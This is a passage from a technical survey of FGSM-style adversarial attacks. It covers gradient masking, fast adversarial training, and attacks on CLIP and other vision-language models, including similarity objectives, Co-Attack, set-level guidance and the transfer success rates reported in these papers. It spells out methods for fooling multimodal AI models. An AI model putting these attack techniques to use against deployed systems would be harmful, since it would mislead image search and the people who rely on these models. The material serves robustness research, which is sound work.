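| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
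| Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | ViT, a vision transformer | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |

With white-box access, iteration is clearly worth the extra computation. When the perturbations were transferred to other models, a single step did better than plain iteration, and in two of the three cases it did only slightly worse than iteration with momentum. FGSM even fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50, the model Wang and colleagues used to compute the perturbations, although VGG-16 may be easier to fool.

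The computation an attack needs is roughly proportional to the number of gradients it computes. Momentum adds almost no computation because it reuses gradients the attacker has already computed. Random restarts multiply the computation by the number of starts. For example, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tested their networks in *Fast is better than free* with 50 steps from each of ten starts.

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Gradients per picture |
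|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Iterative FGSM at 8 levels, Kurakin and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Momentum FGSM, untargeted, Wang and colleagues | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Targeted transfer attacks, Wang and colleagues | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, Wong and colleagues | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| PGD on MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |

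### Why resisting FGSM proves little

FGSM can fail because the network is robust, or because the gradient at the original picture points in a useless direction. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. Training on FGSM images can cause gradient masking, because the loss on those images becomes small either when the network becomes hard to fool anywhere within the budget or when its loss becomes so curved near the training pictures that FGSM no longer finds the perturbations that would fool it.

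Kurakin and colleagues' results on ImageNet point to the second. They trained Inception v3 on images altered by a single gradient step towards the least likely label. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 8 levels, this training raised accuracy against the single-step attack from 27.2% to 74.5%, but raised accuracy against the iterated version only from 1.8% to 3.0%.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, examined the same network with a budget of 16/256. The usual single step gave an error rate of 26.6%. When they used half the budget to move each value up or down at random and the other half for a sign step from there, the error rate rose to 64.8%, still with one gradient computation. Two ordinary gradient steps reached only 58.3%, so the gradient at the original picture was "worse than random directions". That gradient was larger on average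 than in the ordinary network, so it hadn't vanished. Perturbations computed on Inception v4 also fooled the trained network more often (36.3%) than a single step using its own gradient did.

The test can also mislead in a simpler way. The attacker uses the correct label to compute the FGSM perturbation, and a network trained on such images can learn to recognise the pattern that goes with each label. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. Their FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on unaltered ones. They recommend computing the perturbation from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one.

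On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, Wong and colleagues trained a network on images altered by plain FGSM. It correctly classified 85.18% of unaltered images and 0.00% of those altered by PGD. When they started each training attack from a random point and took a step of 10/255, clipping the result to the budget, accuracy against PGD rose to 46.06%. With a step of 16/255, it was 0.00% again, a failure they named catastrophic overfitting.

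The collapse is sudden. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, repeated plain FGSM training and saw accuracy against ten-step PGD fall from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data), while the network continued to resist FGSM. In a rerun with frequent checkpoints, most of the fall happened within 75 batches, while accuracy on unaltered images rose.

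Pan also explains that training doesn't undo the damage because the damage barely changes the training loss, which leaves almost nothing to correct. A running average of the weights stayed robust through the collapse, so Pan moved in small stages from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, but 69% to 77% of the robustness disappeared.

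A few extra steps may not reveal the problem. Pan's collapsed network had 86% accuracy under PGD with three steps of 2/255. FGSM overestimates robustness even without a collapse. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had 56.1% accuracy under FGSM but 45.8% under 20-step PGD.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner list warning signs of masked gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). These include a single-step attack that beats an iterative one and a black-box attack that beats a white-box one, as happened with the perturbations from Inception v4. The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a defence based on random noise that showed none of the five signs researchers usually check, but was still vulnerable when the attacker averaged gradients over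 the noise.

### What researchers use FGSM for now

Today the single step is mainly used to make training images with little compute. Each batch needs one gradient for the attack and one for the weights, so FGSM training takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training. By the same count, training with seven-step PGD takes about eight times as much.

Much of the recent work tries to keep this saving in training time while avoiding the collapse. GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion's *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), penalises differences in direction between the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random point nearby. It prevents the collapse but makes training about three times slower, which cancels most of the time saved.

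Newer methods need less compute. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty fast training methods using the same networks and training data. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy measured under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.3% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with a random start | 43.1% | 1,902 s |
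| GradAlign | 48.0% | 5,612 s |
| LIET, a single-step method that removes label information | 50.0% | 2,605 s |
| PGD | 44.3% | 6,954 s |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.5% | 7,027 s |

LIET comes within half a percentage point of the best PGD result and takes 37% as long. Plain FGSM looks better here than in Wong and colleagues' test, probably because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best against PGD during training. That version would come from before any collapse.

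Pan's own method resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy against PGD drops sharply. It reached 50.45%, and none of its four runs collapsed, while half the runs without the reset did. Pan calculates that, with so few runs, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 53%.

Momentum FGSM instead serves as a component of transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues use it as the default base for four of their six attack families, including those that transform the picture before computing each gradient and those that attack several models at once.

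As an attack, single-step FGSM is now mostly a weak baseline. In *The Power of Decaying Steps*, FGSM lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about text in pictures from 47.3% to 37.2%, while PGD lowered it to 22.1%.

Many attacks with "FGSM" in their name are iterative, and some papers give the one-step formula but use ten or more steps. Mądry and colleagues write PGD as FGSM with a superscript k, and the library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements the basic iterative method as PGD without a random start. So readers need to check the experimental settings for the number of steps. A step size listed separately from the budget, such as 2/255 for a budget of 8/255, usually means the attack was iterative.

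## How is the class loss replaced by an image-text similarity score?

The derivation of FGSM uses only the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels, so an attacker can keep the sign step and replace the loss with any differentiable score L that they want to raise.

Attacks on dual encoders such as CLIP mostly use one of four objectives. The attacker can raise the cross-entropy over a list of class descriptions, lower or raise the image's similarity to one text, increase the distance from the image's original vector, or raise its similarity to some texts while lowering it to others. All four require the weights of the image encoder, or of a similar encoder for transfer attacks. They differ in what else the attacker must know and in how much we can conclude from a high value of L.

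### What each objective requires

Zero-shot cross-entropy is the loss closest to the original method. The picture has similarity $s_i$ to class description i, and a softmax with temperature τ converts these similarities into probabilities $p_i$. The attacker increases the loss $L = -\log p_y$, where y is the correct class.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor as Probe*, use this loss for most of their tests of a defence for CLIP. *ATAC* (2025), which describes another defence, assumes that a white-box attacker knows the correct label as well as the model. The attacker also needs the list of descriptions, which isn't part of the model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues give the attacker this knowledge but not the defender, who has to make the encoder robust without knowing what it will be used to classify. The attack works if a wrong description has the highest similarity to the image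 or, for a targeted attack, if the chosen description does.

To attack a single similarity, the attacker sets L to $-s(x,t)$ to push the picture away from a text t, or to $s(x,t)$ to pull it closer. This needs only one text vector, so it also works on an image search engine with no list of classes. Lowering the score is only a weak success, because the attacker usually wants a different label or ranking. Researchers who raise the score use stricter tests. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) compares each altered input with a genuine match for the target, and reports that the altered input was far closer to the target in every experiment. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025), which tests a defence against such images, counts how often the target label ranks first or in the top five.

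An attacker who has no text at all can push the picture's vector away from where it started:

$$L(x') = -\,\hat u(x')^{\top}\hat u(x),$$

where $\hat u$ is the image vector divided by its length. This requires only the image encoder. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four models that write text about pictures, using a squared distance instead of a cosine. The image encoders held between 1.6% and 18% of these models' parameters. On one of the models, an attack through the encoder took about 100 seconds, while an attack through the whole model had not succeeded after 20 minutes. The distance doesn't reveal whether the model's description of the picture has changed, so they asked each model for a one-sentence description and had another language model judge whether its meaning differed from the original.

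A contrastive objective uses several texts. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, take M captions $t_m$ that describe the picture and K captions $n_k$ chosen at random from other pictures, and raise

$$L = \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K} s(x,n_k) - \sum_{m=1}^{M} s(x,t_m),$$

where λ sets how much the mismatched captions count. They argue that attacks which only lower the matching scores push a picture away from its meaning without pulling it towards another one. They want the perturbation to transfer, so they count it as a success when a model they did not use to compute it retrieves the wrong items.

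| Objective | Needed besides the image encoder | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot cross-entropy | All class descriptions, the temperature, and the correct or target label | A wrong description, or the chosen one, ranks first |
| Lower the similarity to one text | That text | The score falls |
| Raise the similarity to one text | That text | The score beats a genuine match, or the text ranks first |
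| Distance from the clean vector | Nothing | The vector moves; its effect needs a separate test |
| Contrastive, several texts | Matching and mismatched captions | Wrong items outrank the right ones |

### The gradient of a similarity score

Write u for the image vector before normalisation, $\hat u = u/\|u\|$ for the same vector at length 1, and t for a text vector that already has length 1. The similarity is $s = u^{\top}t/\|u\|$. Both the numerator and the denominator depend on u, so the quotient rule gives

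$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial u} = \frac{t}{\|u\|} - \frac{(u^{\top}t)\,u}{\|u\|^3} = \frac{t - s\,\hat u}{\|u\|}.$$

The attacker controls the pixels, not u, and has to follow the change back through the encoder. The encoder's Jacobian J is a grid of derivatives with one row for each entry of u and one column for each colour value in the picture. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_x s = \frac{J^{\top}(t - s\,\hat u)}{\|u\|}.$$

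For a vector of 512 entries and a picture with 150,528 colour values, J would contain about 77 million numbers, but backpropagation calculates the product without constructing J. Some heatmaps use the vector of a single image patch, for which the same formula holds.

The term $s\,\hat u$ is the part of t that lies along the image vector. Subtracting it leaves only the part perpendicular to the image vector, because changing the length of u does not change the cosine. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) notes that the gradient with respect to u has length $\sin\varphi/\|u\|$, where φ is the angle between the two vectors. The gradient is largest when the vectors are at right angles and zero when they point in the same direction. CLIP's matching pairs are much closer to being at right angles. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image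 Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023) notes that even a text that fits a picture well typically has a similarity of only about 0.3, which makes sin φ about 0.95.

Dividing by $\|u\|$ matters in training, where Draganov and colleagues found that long vectors slow learning. It doesn't affect FGSM because it multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same positive number, so the signs stay the same.

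For cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to $s_i$ is $p_i/\tau$ for a wrong description and $(p_y - 1)/\tau$ for the correct one. Adding up the contributions gives

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{1-p_y}{\tau}\Big(\sum_{i\neq y} q_i\,\nabla_x s_i - \nabla_x s_y\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_y}.$$

The weights $q_i$ add up to 1 and give each wrong description's share of the probability the model doesn't assign to the correct one. Raising the cross-entropy therefore lowers the image's similarity to the correct description relative to a weighted average of its similarities to the wrong ones, in which the most similar wrong description has the largest weight. Draganov and colleagues derive a gradient of the same kind for contrastive training, where each unrelated item's weight depends on its similarity.

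The temperature affects these weights. Suppose a picture of a cat has a similarity of 0.28 to "cat", 0.22 to "dog" and 0.20 to "horse". At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, "dog" gets 88% of the weight and "horse" 12%. At a temperature of 1, they get 50.5% and 49.5%, so the attack pushes the image about equally towards both. An attacker who forgets to divide by the temperature can therefore get a different sign step. With only two descriptions, the temperature can't change the sign step, because the single wrong description always has all the weight.

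Wang, Zhang and colleagues also test a targeted loss that doesn't depend on the temperature, called the difference of logits ratio:

$$L = -\frac{s_y - s_{\text{target}}}{s_{(1)} - \tfrac12\,(s_{(3)} + s_{(4)})},$$

where $s_{(k)}$ is the k-th highest similarity. Multiplying all the similarities by 100 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same.

Every cosine-based objective above has a gradient of the form $J^{\top}v_{\perp}/\|u\|$, up to a positive factor, and the objectives differ only in $v$. Here $v$ is a mixture of the vectors that the attacker moves the image vector $u$ towards or away from, and $v_{\perp}$ is the part of $v$ perpendicular to $u$.

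| Aim | v |
|---|---|
| Lower the similarity to t | $-t$ |
| Raise the similarity to t | $t$ |
| Raise the cross-entropy | $\sum_{i\neq y} q_i t_i - t_y$ |
| Move away from the clean vector $\hat u_0$ | $-\hat u_0$ |
| Contrastive | $\lambda\sum_k n_k - \sum_m t_m$ |
| Raise the lowest of several similarities | The text that currently scores lowest |

The cross-entropy and contrastive rows look alike, but cross-entropy recalculates its weights as the scores change, while the contrastive objective keeps them fixed.

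The last row is the objective that Freiberger and colleagues used to make one picture match many texts at once. They raised the lowest similarity instead of the average so that the picture could not match a few texts very well and the rest badly. Starting from an existing picture, they took 1,000 sign steps of one level each within a budget of 15 levels. The result had a similarity of 0.45 to 0.49 to the titles of ten famous artworks, while the artworks scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles, so the altered picture would outrank all ten in an image search. Budgets of 10 levels or less gave poor results.

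### Why lowering one similarity may not change the answer

To see how much the objectives can differ, suppose that vectors have only two entries and the attacker can move the image vector directly. The image vector is (1, 0), the vector for "cat" is (0.8, 0.6) and the vector for "dog" is (0.6, 0.8). The image's similarity is 0.80 to "cat" and 0.60 to "dog", so the label is "cat".

At this point, the gradient of the cat similarity is

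$$(0.8,\,0.6) - 0.8\,(1,\,0) = (0,\,0.6),$$

and the same calculation for "dog" gives (0, 0.8). An attacker who wants to lower the cat similarity reduces the second entry. That also lowers the dog similarity, and does so faster. An attacker who raises the cross-entropy follows the difference between the two gradients, (0, 0.2), and increases the second entry. The two attackers move in exactly opposite directions.

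| Image vector | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.60 | cat |
| (1, −0.3) | 0.59 | 0.34 | cat |
| (1, −1.2) | 0.05 | −0.23 | cat |
| (1, 1.2) | 0.97 | 1.00 | dog |

Moving to (1, −0.3) lowers the cat similarity from 0.80 to 0.59 but puts "cat" further ahead of "dog". Going further in that direction never changes the label, even as the cat similarity falls toward −0.6. Moving to (1, 1.2) raises both similarities but puts "dog" ahead. At a temperature of 0.01, the model would give "dog" a probability of 93%.

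The attack on the cat similarity fails because the two text vectors are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.96, so moving away from one also means moving away from the other. Something similar can happen in CLIP, where the descriptions share most of their wording. Zhang, Huang and colleagues argue that perturbations computed against a single template often exploit the phrase "photo of a" rather than the class.

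They tested this on six animal classes from ImageNet, using PGD to lower each picture's similarity to its template. That similarity fell for every picture. But similarity to richer descriptions written by a language model, such as "A platypus looks like a beaver with a duck's bill", fell for only 64.8% of the pictures. When they compared these descriptions with separate patches of each picture, the score fell for only 28.6%, and some pictures matched their class better after the attack. Their own attack lowers the average similarity to several descriptions, after filtering out those that don't fit the class.

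These percentages describe similarity scores rather than predicted labels. An iterated attack on one similarity can still greatly reduce accuracy when there are many classes. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' test on ImageNet, 50 steps that lowered only the similarity to the correct description reduced the accuracy of undefended CLIP from 63.9% to 0.0%, with a budget of 4/255. To keep the label correct, the correct description would have to score higher than 999 others even as its own score fell. The failure in the two-entry example is therefore more likely when there are few classes with similar descriptions, or when the attacker takes only one small step.

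### Fort's attacks on CLIP

Fort's first attacks on CLIP used targeted cross-entropy. Fort multiplied the gradient itself, rather than its sign, by an arbitrary step size of 0.1, so these attacks are related to FGSM but are not versions of it.

The altered pictures could also match other words for the chosen class, as with the cat that became a "jet". Fort found this effect much weaker for vague descriptions, although a picture of an airplane altered to match "deer" still matched "animal that lives in the forest and has antlers". Fort gives examples but no success rates.

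Fort's result seems to conflict with that of Zhang, Huang and colleagues, whose perturbations often failed when the wording changed. Their different objectives may explain this. Fort increased the image's similarity to a text, and a vector close to "frog" is likely to be close to "toad" too. Zhang, Huang and colleagues reduced the image's similarity to a text, which doesn't determine where the image's vector ends up.

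In March 2021, OpenAI showed that a note with the word "iPod" stuck on an apple could fool CLIP, without using gradients. In *Pixels still beat text*, Fort pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 pictures to test whether the writing or a pixel perturbation was stronger. With the correct name on every picture, CLIP labelled all 10,000 test images correctly, including the roughly one in eight it had previously got wrong. A wrong name usually changed the label to whatever was written. In both cases, a small perturbation could easily change the label to a class that was neither in the picture nor written on it.

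For these attacks, Fort followed the gradient of the target's probability instead of its logarithm. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$, the two gradients differ only by a positive factor, so an attacker who uses only the sign would take the same step with either.

Fort also limited which pixels the attack could change. In one example, an attack on the whole picture gave "automobile" a probability of 98%, and an attack on everything except the sticker gave it 96%. With the same budget, attacks on the sticker alone often failed to change the label. Fort suggests this may be because the sticker covers a small area. That fits the earlier calculation that the effect of a sign step grows with the number of values it changes. When Fort cut out an attacked sticker and pasted it onto a new picture, CLIP gave the label of the object in the new picture.

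### Why distance from the clean vector needs a random start

FGSM fails completely if the attacker uses it to increase the distance from the clean vector. In the formula for the gradient of a similarity, the text vector t is now the clean image vector $\hat u$ itself. At the clean picture, the similarity s is 1, so

$$t - s\,\hat u = \hat u - \hat u = 0.$$

At the clean picture, every entry of the gradient is zero, so its sign is also zero and the step returns the original picture. This happens with any smooth measure of distance from the clean picture, including a cosine one, because the distance is zero there and never negative, which makes the clean picture a minimum. In the expansion used earlier to explain overshooting, the term $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ vanishes and only the curvature is left.

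The same problem arises in adversarial training. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), which introduced the training method TRADES, uses perturbations that make a classifier's output differ as much as possible from its output on the clean picture. The gradient of this difference is zero at the clean picture, so TRADES first adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the picture.

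A little noise is enough because the encoder amplifies some parts of it more than others. If the noise is r, the image vector moves by about Jr, and the gradient of the squared distance is

$$\nabla L \approx 2\,J^{\top}J\,r.$$

Multiplying by $J^{\top}J$ strengthens the parts of the noise the encoder is most sensitive to. Making $r$ a thousand times smaller makes the gradient a thousand times smaller but doesn't change its signs, so the sign step stays the same.

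Zini and colleagues use noise with a scale of only $10^{-6}$. That can work in 32-bit arithmetic, but in the common 16-bit format, numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, so noise this small would mostly disappear in rounding. It is also unclear whether their attack uses the sign of the gradient, because they call it iterative FGSM but their pseudocode multiplies the gradient itself by a step size. Taking the sign makes the first step full-sized however small the noise is, whereas without it the first step is proportional to the noise and the attack starts very slowly unless the step size is large. Their targeted attack needs no noise, because it moves the image vector towards that of a different picture and so its gradient isn't zero at the start.

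The random start also affects where the picture ends up. In the cat and dog example, the vectors (1, 1.2) and (1, −1.2) are equally far from (1, 0), with a cosine of 0.64, but only the first has the label "dog". An attacker who measures only the distance can't tell them apart, so the random noise determines which way the vector moves. This would matter less with many classes, where most large movements are likely to make some wrong description the best match. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues used this objective on ImageNet, with 50 steps of PGD, CLIP's accuracy fell to 0.1%.

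Distance does at least limit what an attack can do to the scores. For a text vector of length 1,

$$\big|\hat u(x')^{\top}t - \hat u(x)^{\top}t\big| \le \|\hat u(x') - \hat u(x)\|,$$

so no similarity can change by more than the image vector moves. *Robust CLIP* (2024) proves a related result for two versions of an encoder: if retraining barely moves the image vectors, it also preserves their similarities to texts. The reverse isn't true, because an image vector can move a long way without changing which text is closest.

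### From FGSM to Co-Attack

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, make the change from labels to vectors explicit. They start with FGSM against a classifier C:

$$\delta_i = \varepsilon_i\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal L_c(C(x_i),\hat y)\big).$$

The subscript i stands for "image", $\mathcal L_c$ is the cross-entropy loss and $\hat y$ is the correct label. Many tasks that combine images and text, such as finding the right caption for a picture, have no fixed classes and so no such label. They therefore replace the classifier with the image encoder $E_i$ and the label with the clean picture's vector:

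$$\delta_i = \varepsilon_i\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_i'}\mathcal L(E_i(x_i'),E_i(x_i))\big).$$

Here $x_i'$ is the altered picture. The new loss $\mathcal L$ comes from the TRADES paper and is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. An attacker can turn vectors into such lists with a softmax.

If the attacker applies the second equation as written, starting from the clean picture, the perturbation is zero, because the divergence between two identical lists is at its minimum and its gradient there is zero. Zhang, Yi and Sang used ten steps of PGD with a budget of 2/255 in their experiments, and PGD's usual random start avoids this problem.

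Their full method, Co-Attack, changes the caption as well as the picture. Changing them separately can be counterproductive. If the image vector and the text vector both move in the same direction, the similarity between them may hardly change. Co-Attack therefore alters the caption first, giving $x_t'$, and then looks for the picture that maximises

$$\mathcal L(E_i(x_i'),E_i(x_i)) + \alpha\,\mathcal L(E_i(x_i'),E_t(x_t')),$$

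where $E_t$ is the text encoder and α is 3 in most of their experiments. The first term moves the picture away from its original vector, and the second moves it away from the altered caption. The second term also gives the attacker a usable gradient at the clean picture, because the image and text vectors differ from the start.

### Models that fuse image and text

In a dual encoder, the image vector doesn't depend on the text. Fused models such as ALBEF and TCL add a third network, a multimodal encoder $E_m$, which combines the outputs of the image and text encoders into one joint vector. To attack this vector, Zhang, Yi and Sang replace $E_i(x_i')$ in the second equation with $E_m(E_i(x_i'),E_t(x_t))$. The attacker must then know the accompanying text, since the same change to an image can have a different effect with a different text.

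Some fused models still use similarity scores in an intermediate step. When ALBEF searches for a caption, it first selects candidates by comparing separate image and text vectors, then ranks them by a matching score computed from the joint vector. An attacker can try to keep the right caption out of the candidates or lower its final rank. For other tasks, such as visual entailment, ALBEF outputs a label. It classifies a picture as supporting a sentence, contradicting it or doing neither, so the attacker can return to ordinary cross-entropy over these three classes.

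In one entailment example from Zhang, Yi and Sang, altering only the picture changed ALBEF's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but altering the picture and sentence independently did not. An attacker wants the two changes to push a joint vector in the same direction, but to push the two separate vectors of a dual encoder apart.

In *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models*, Ramesh Babu, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) combine the two designs. They train a model to turn a picture and a question into a joint vector that lies close to the vector of the correct answer. Their attack begins from a random start and takes repeated sign steps to lower the cosine similarity between these vectors, with a budget of 8/255. They use the model only to compute perturbations, which they then test on other models that answer questions about pictures.

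### Why words need substitution

A sign step can't change a caption. Raising a colour value from 0.50 to 0.53 gives another valid colour, but a word isn't a number that can be raised by 0.03. Language models represent each word or part of a word as a vector, and an attacker can compute a gradient with respect to that vector. But adding a small step to it almost always gives a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

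Attackers therefore try out replacements. Zhang, Yi and Sang look for the altered caption whose vector is furthest from the original:

$$\max_{x_t'}\ \|E_t(x_t') - E_t(x_t)\|.$$

They change the text with BERT-Attack, which gets plausible substitutes from a language model, and allow it to replace one token (a word or part of a word) with one of ten candidates. The budget for text is a number of tokens, while the budget for images is a change in brightness. Li and colleagues use the same settings but alternate between text and image. They choose new words based on the current picture, then change the picture based on the new words using a series of sign steps with momentum, and repeat.

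Ramesh Babu and colleagues use gradients for text too. At each position in the question, they optimise a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, which can change gradually as pixels do, and then draw words from those probabilities. They add two penalties to the similarity score, one for text that a language model finds unlikely and one for text that strays from the original meaning. Text needs these penalties because changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, whereas an image attack needs only a simple limit on the change to each pixel.

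## How much damage do similarity attacks do?

Researchers mostly measure the damage on retrieval tasks. In image-to-text retrieval, a model ranks all the captions in a collection by how well they fit a given picture. In text-to-image retrieval, it ranks the pictures by how well they fit a given caption. The usual collection is the Flickr30K test set, which has 1,000 photos with five human-written captions each. An attack succeeds at rank 1 if it puts a wrong item at the top of the ranking. Unless noted otherwise, the success rates below are for image-to-text retrieval at rank 1 on Flickr30K.

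The attacks behind these results take between 8 and 50 gradient steps or train a separate network to produce the perturbation, so none of them is single-step FGSM. With white-box access, a single step would almost certainly do less damage. It is harder to guess how well a single step would transfer, since between classifiers it sometimes transferred better than plain iteration.

### Attacks with full access to the model

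Co-Attack, a 2022 method, changes a caption and then fits the picture's perturbation to it. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a version of CLIP whose image encoder is the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They replaced one word and perturbed the picture in ten PGD steps with a budget of 2/255. Changing only the word succeeded 19.6% of the time, and changing only the picture succeeded 56.2% of the time. Changing both independently raised the success rate to 64.0%, and coordinating the changes raised it to 73.8%.

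Coordination mattered less on other models and tasks. On ALBEF, the fused model, independent changes did slightly better than coordinated ones in image-to-text retrieval on MSCOCO, a larger collection (60.5% against 58.8%). In visual entailment on the same model, changing the picture alone succeeded 77.3% of the time, coordinated changes to picture and sentence 79.3%, and independent changes only 70.6%, so in that task adding an independent change to the sentence did weaken the attack.

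These numbers are out of date, and comparing them directly with later ones is unwise. In *Set-level Guidance Attack*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023) re-ran the same three attacks on the same version of CLIP, with the same ten steps and budget of 2/255. They got 70.9% for the picture alone, 79.8% for independent changes and 93.3% for Co-Attack.

The most likely explanation is that the two papers count success differently. Dividing each old rate by the new one gives 0.79, 0.80 and 0.79. We would expect these ratios if CLIP finds a right caption for about 80% of the unaltered photos, the old rates are drops in accuracy, and the new ones are shares of the photos that CLIP had got right. Co-Attack's original MSCOCO results also support this explanation. Its success rate on CLIP rises from 51.0% at rank 1 to 78.1% at rank 10, even though pushing every right caption out of the top ten is harder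 than pushing them out of first place. A drop in accuracy can still be larger at rank 10 because the model starts from a higher accuracy there.

Lu and colleagues' own method reached 99.1% on this version of CLIP, so with white-box access there is little left to improve.

### When the attacker has a different model

An attacker who can't compute gradients on the target model has to rely on transfer from a surrogate, a model whose gradients the attacker can compute. Lu and colleagues used ALBEF as the surrogate to attack three other models. TCL has the same architecture as ALBEF but different training objectives. The other two are CLIP models, one with ViT-B/16 and one with ResNet-101, an older convolutional encoder.

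The table gives their success rates at a budget of 2/255, along with those from *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which used the same models, budget and number of steps.

| Attack computed on ALBEF | ALBEF | TCL | CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only (PGD) | 52.5% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| One word only | 11.6% | 12.6% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Both, independently | 65.7% | 17.6% | 31.2% | 32.8% |
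| Co-Attack | 77.2% | 15.2% | 23.6% | 25.1% |
| Set-level guidance | 97.2% | 45.4% | 33.4% | 34.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 99.8% | 73.0% | 52.2% | 59.6% |

Perturbations to the image alone hardly transfer at this budget. On all three target models, replacing one word did more damage than altering every pixel. Set-level guidance beat the replaced word by only four points on CLIP ViT-B/16, and by only one in text-to-image retrieval (44.2% against 43.2%). Much of the transfer from ALBEF to CLIP reported in the literature therefore comes from changing a word, which needs no image gradient.

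CLIP is easier to fool than TCL in the first two rows, even though it is the more distantly related model. The replaced word also affects CLIP more, which suggests that CLIP's correct answers have smaller margins and that almost any disturbance changes more of them.

The linear approximation shows what transfer depends on. Suppose the attacker takes a sign step using the gradient $g^A$ of surrogate A. The loss of target B then changes by about

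$$J_B(x+\eta) - J_B(x) \approx \varepsilon \sum_i g^B_i\,\mathrm{sign}(g^A_i).$$

The effect on B depends on how often the two gradients agree in sign, especially where B's gradient is large. If all entries in B's gradient had the same size and the signs agreed for 55% of the pixels, the loss would rise by 10% as much as it would with a sign step computed on B. A small majority of matching signs can therefore raise the loss, but at a small budget a tenth of the full effect may not change any ranking.

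Techniques from attacks on classifiers help less than one might expect. When Lu and colleagues added momentum to Co-Attack, its success rate rose from 15.2% to 25.4% on TCL but only from 23.6% to 24.9% on CLIP ViT-B/16, and it fell from 77.2% to 64.9% on ALBEF itself. Adding momentum to the independent attack lowered its success rate on every model.

### Set-level guidance

Each photo has five correct captions, and Co-Attack pushes the altered picture away from only one of them. On another model, the picture may still be close to one of the other four, or may even have moved towards it, and the retrieval then counts as correct. Lu and colleagues found that about half of Co-Attack's failures on other models involved these other captions.

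Their remedy is to use all the captions at once. The attack has three stages. First, it replaces one word in each caption $t_i$, choosing the replacement that makes the new caption $t_i'$ least similar to the clean picture. Second, it looks for the picture within the budget that is least similar to all the altered captions, at several sizes:

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{k} s\big(r_k(x'),\,t_i'\big).$$

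Here M is about five, and $r_k$ resizes the picture to 50%, 75%, 100%, 125% or 150%. Third, it chooses the replaced word again, this time to make the caption least similar to the altered picture.

Using several captions gives a direction that depends less on how the surrogate encodes any one sentence. Resizing stops the attack from relying on an exact pixel alignment that won't hold for another model. It also helps in these experiments because ALBEF takes pictures 384 pixels square and CLIP takes them at 224, so Lu and colleagues had to shrink every altered picture to 58% of its width before giving it to CLIP.

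Of Co-Attack's successes on ALBEF, 50.5% failed on TCL because of another caption. With set-level guidance, the share was 28.9%. The effect of resizing is clearest in *Boosting Transferability in Vision-Language Attacks via Diversification along the Intersection Region* (Gao, Jia and colleagues, 2024), which re-ran set-level guidance at the larger budget of 8/255. Resizing raised the share of attacks that transferred to TCL from 70.1% to 87.9%. The gain on CLIP ViT-B/16 was smaller, from 30.6% to 36.7%.

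### The best transfer rates so far

Most papers since then have used a budget of 8/255, which makes transfer much easier. At 8/255, even a plain PGD perturbation of the image alone fools TCL 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.1% at 2/255. The newer attacks mostly keep the structure of set-level guidance and try to make the perturbation depend less on the surrogate.

Gao and colleagues compute gradients at random mixtures of the clean picture, the current altered picture and the one before it. They also choose which word to replace mainly by its distance from the clean picture, which the surrogate has not influenced. Raising the clean picture's weight in that choice from 0.2 to 0.6 increased the attack's success rate on CLIP ViT-B/16 from about 42% to 46%.

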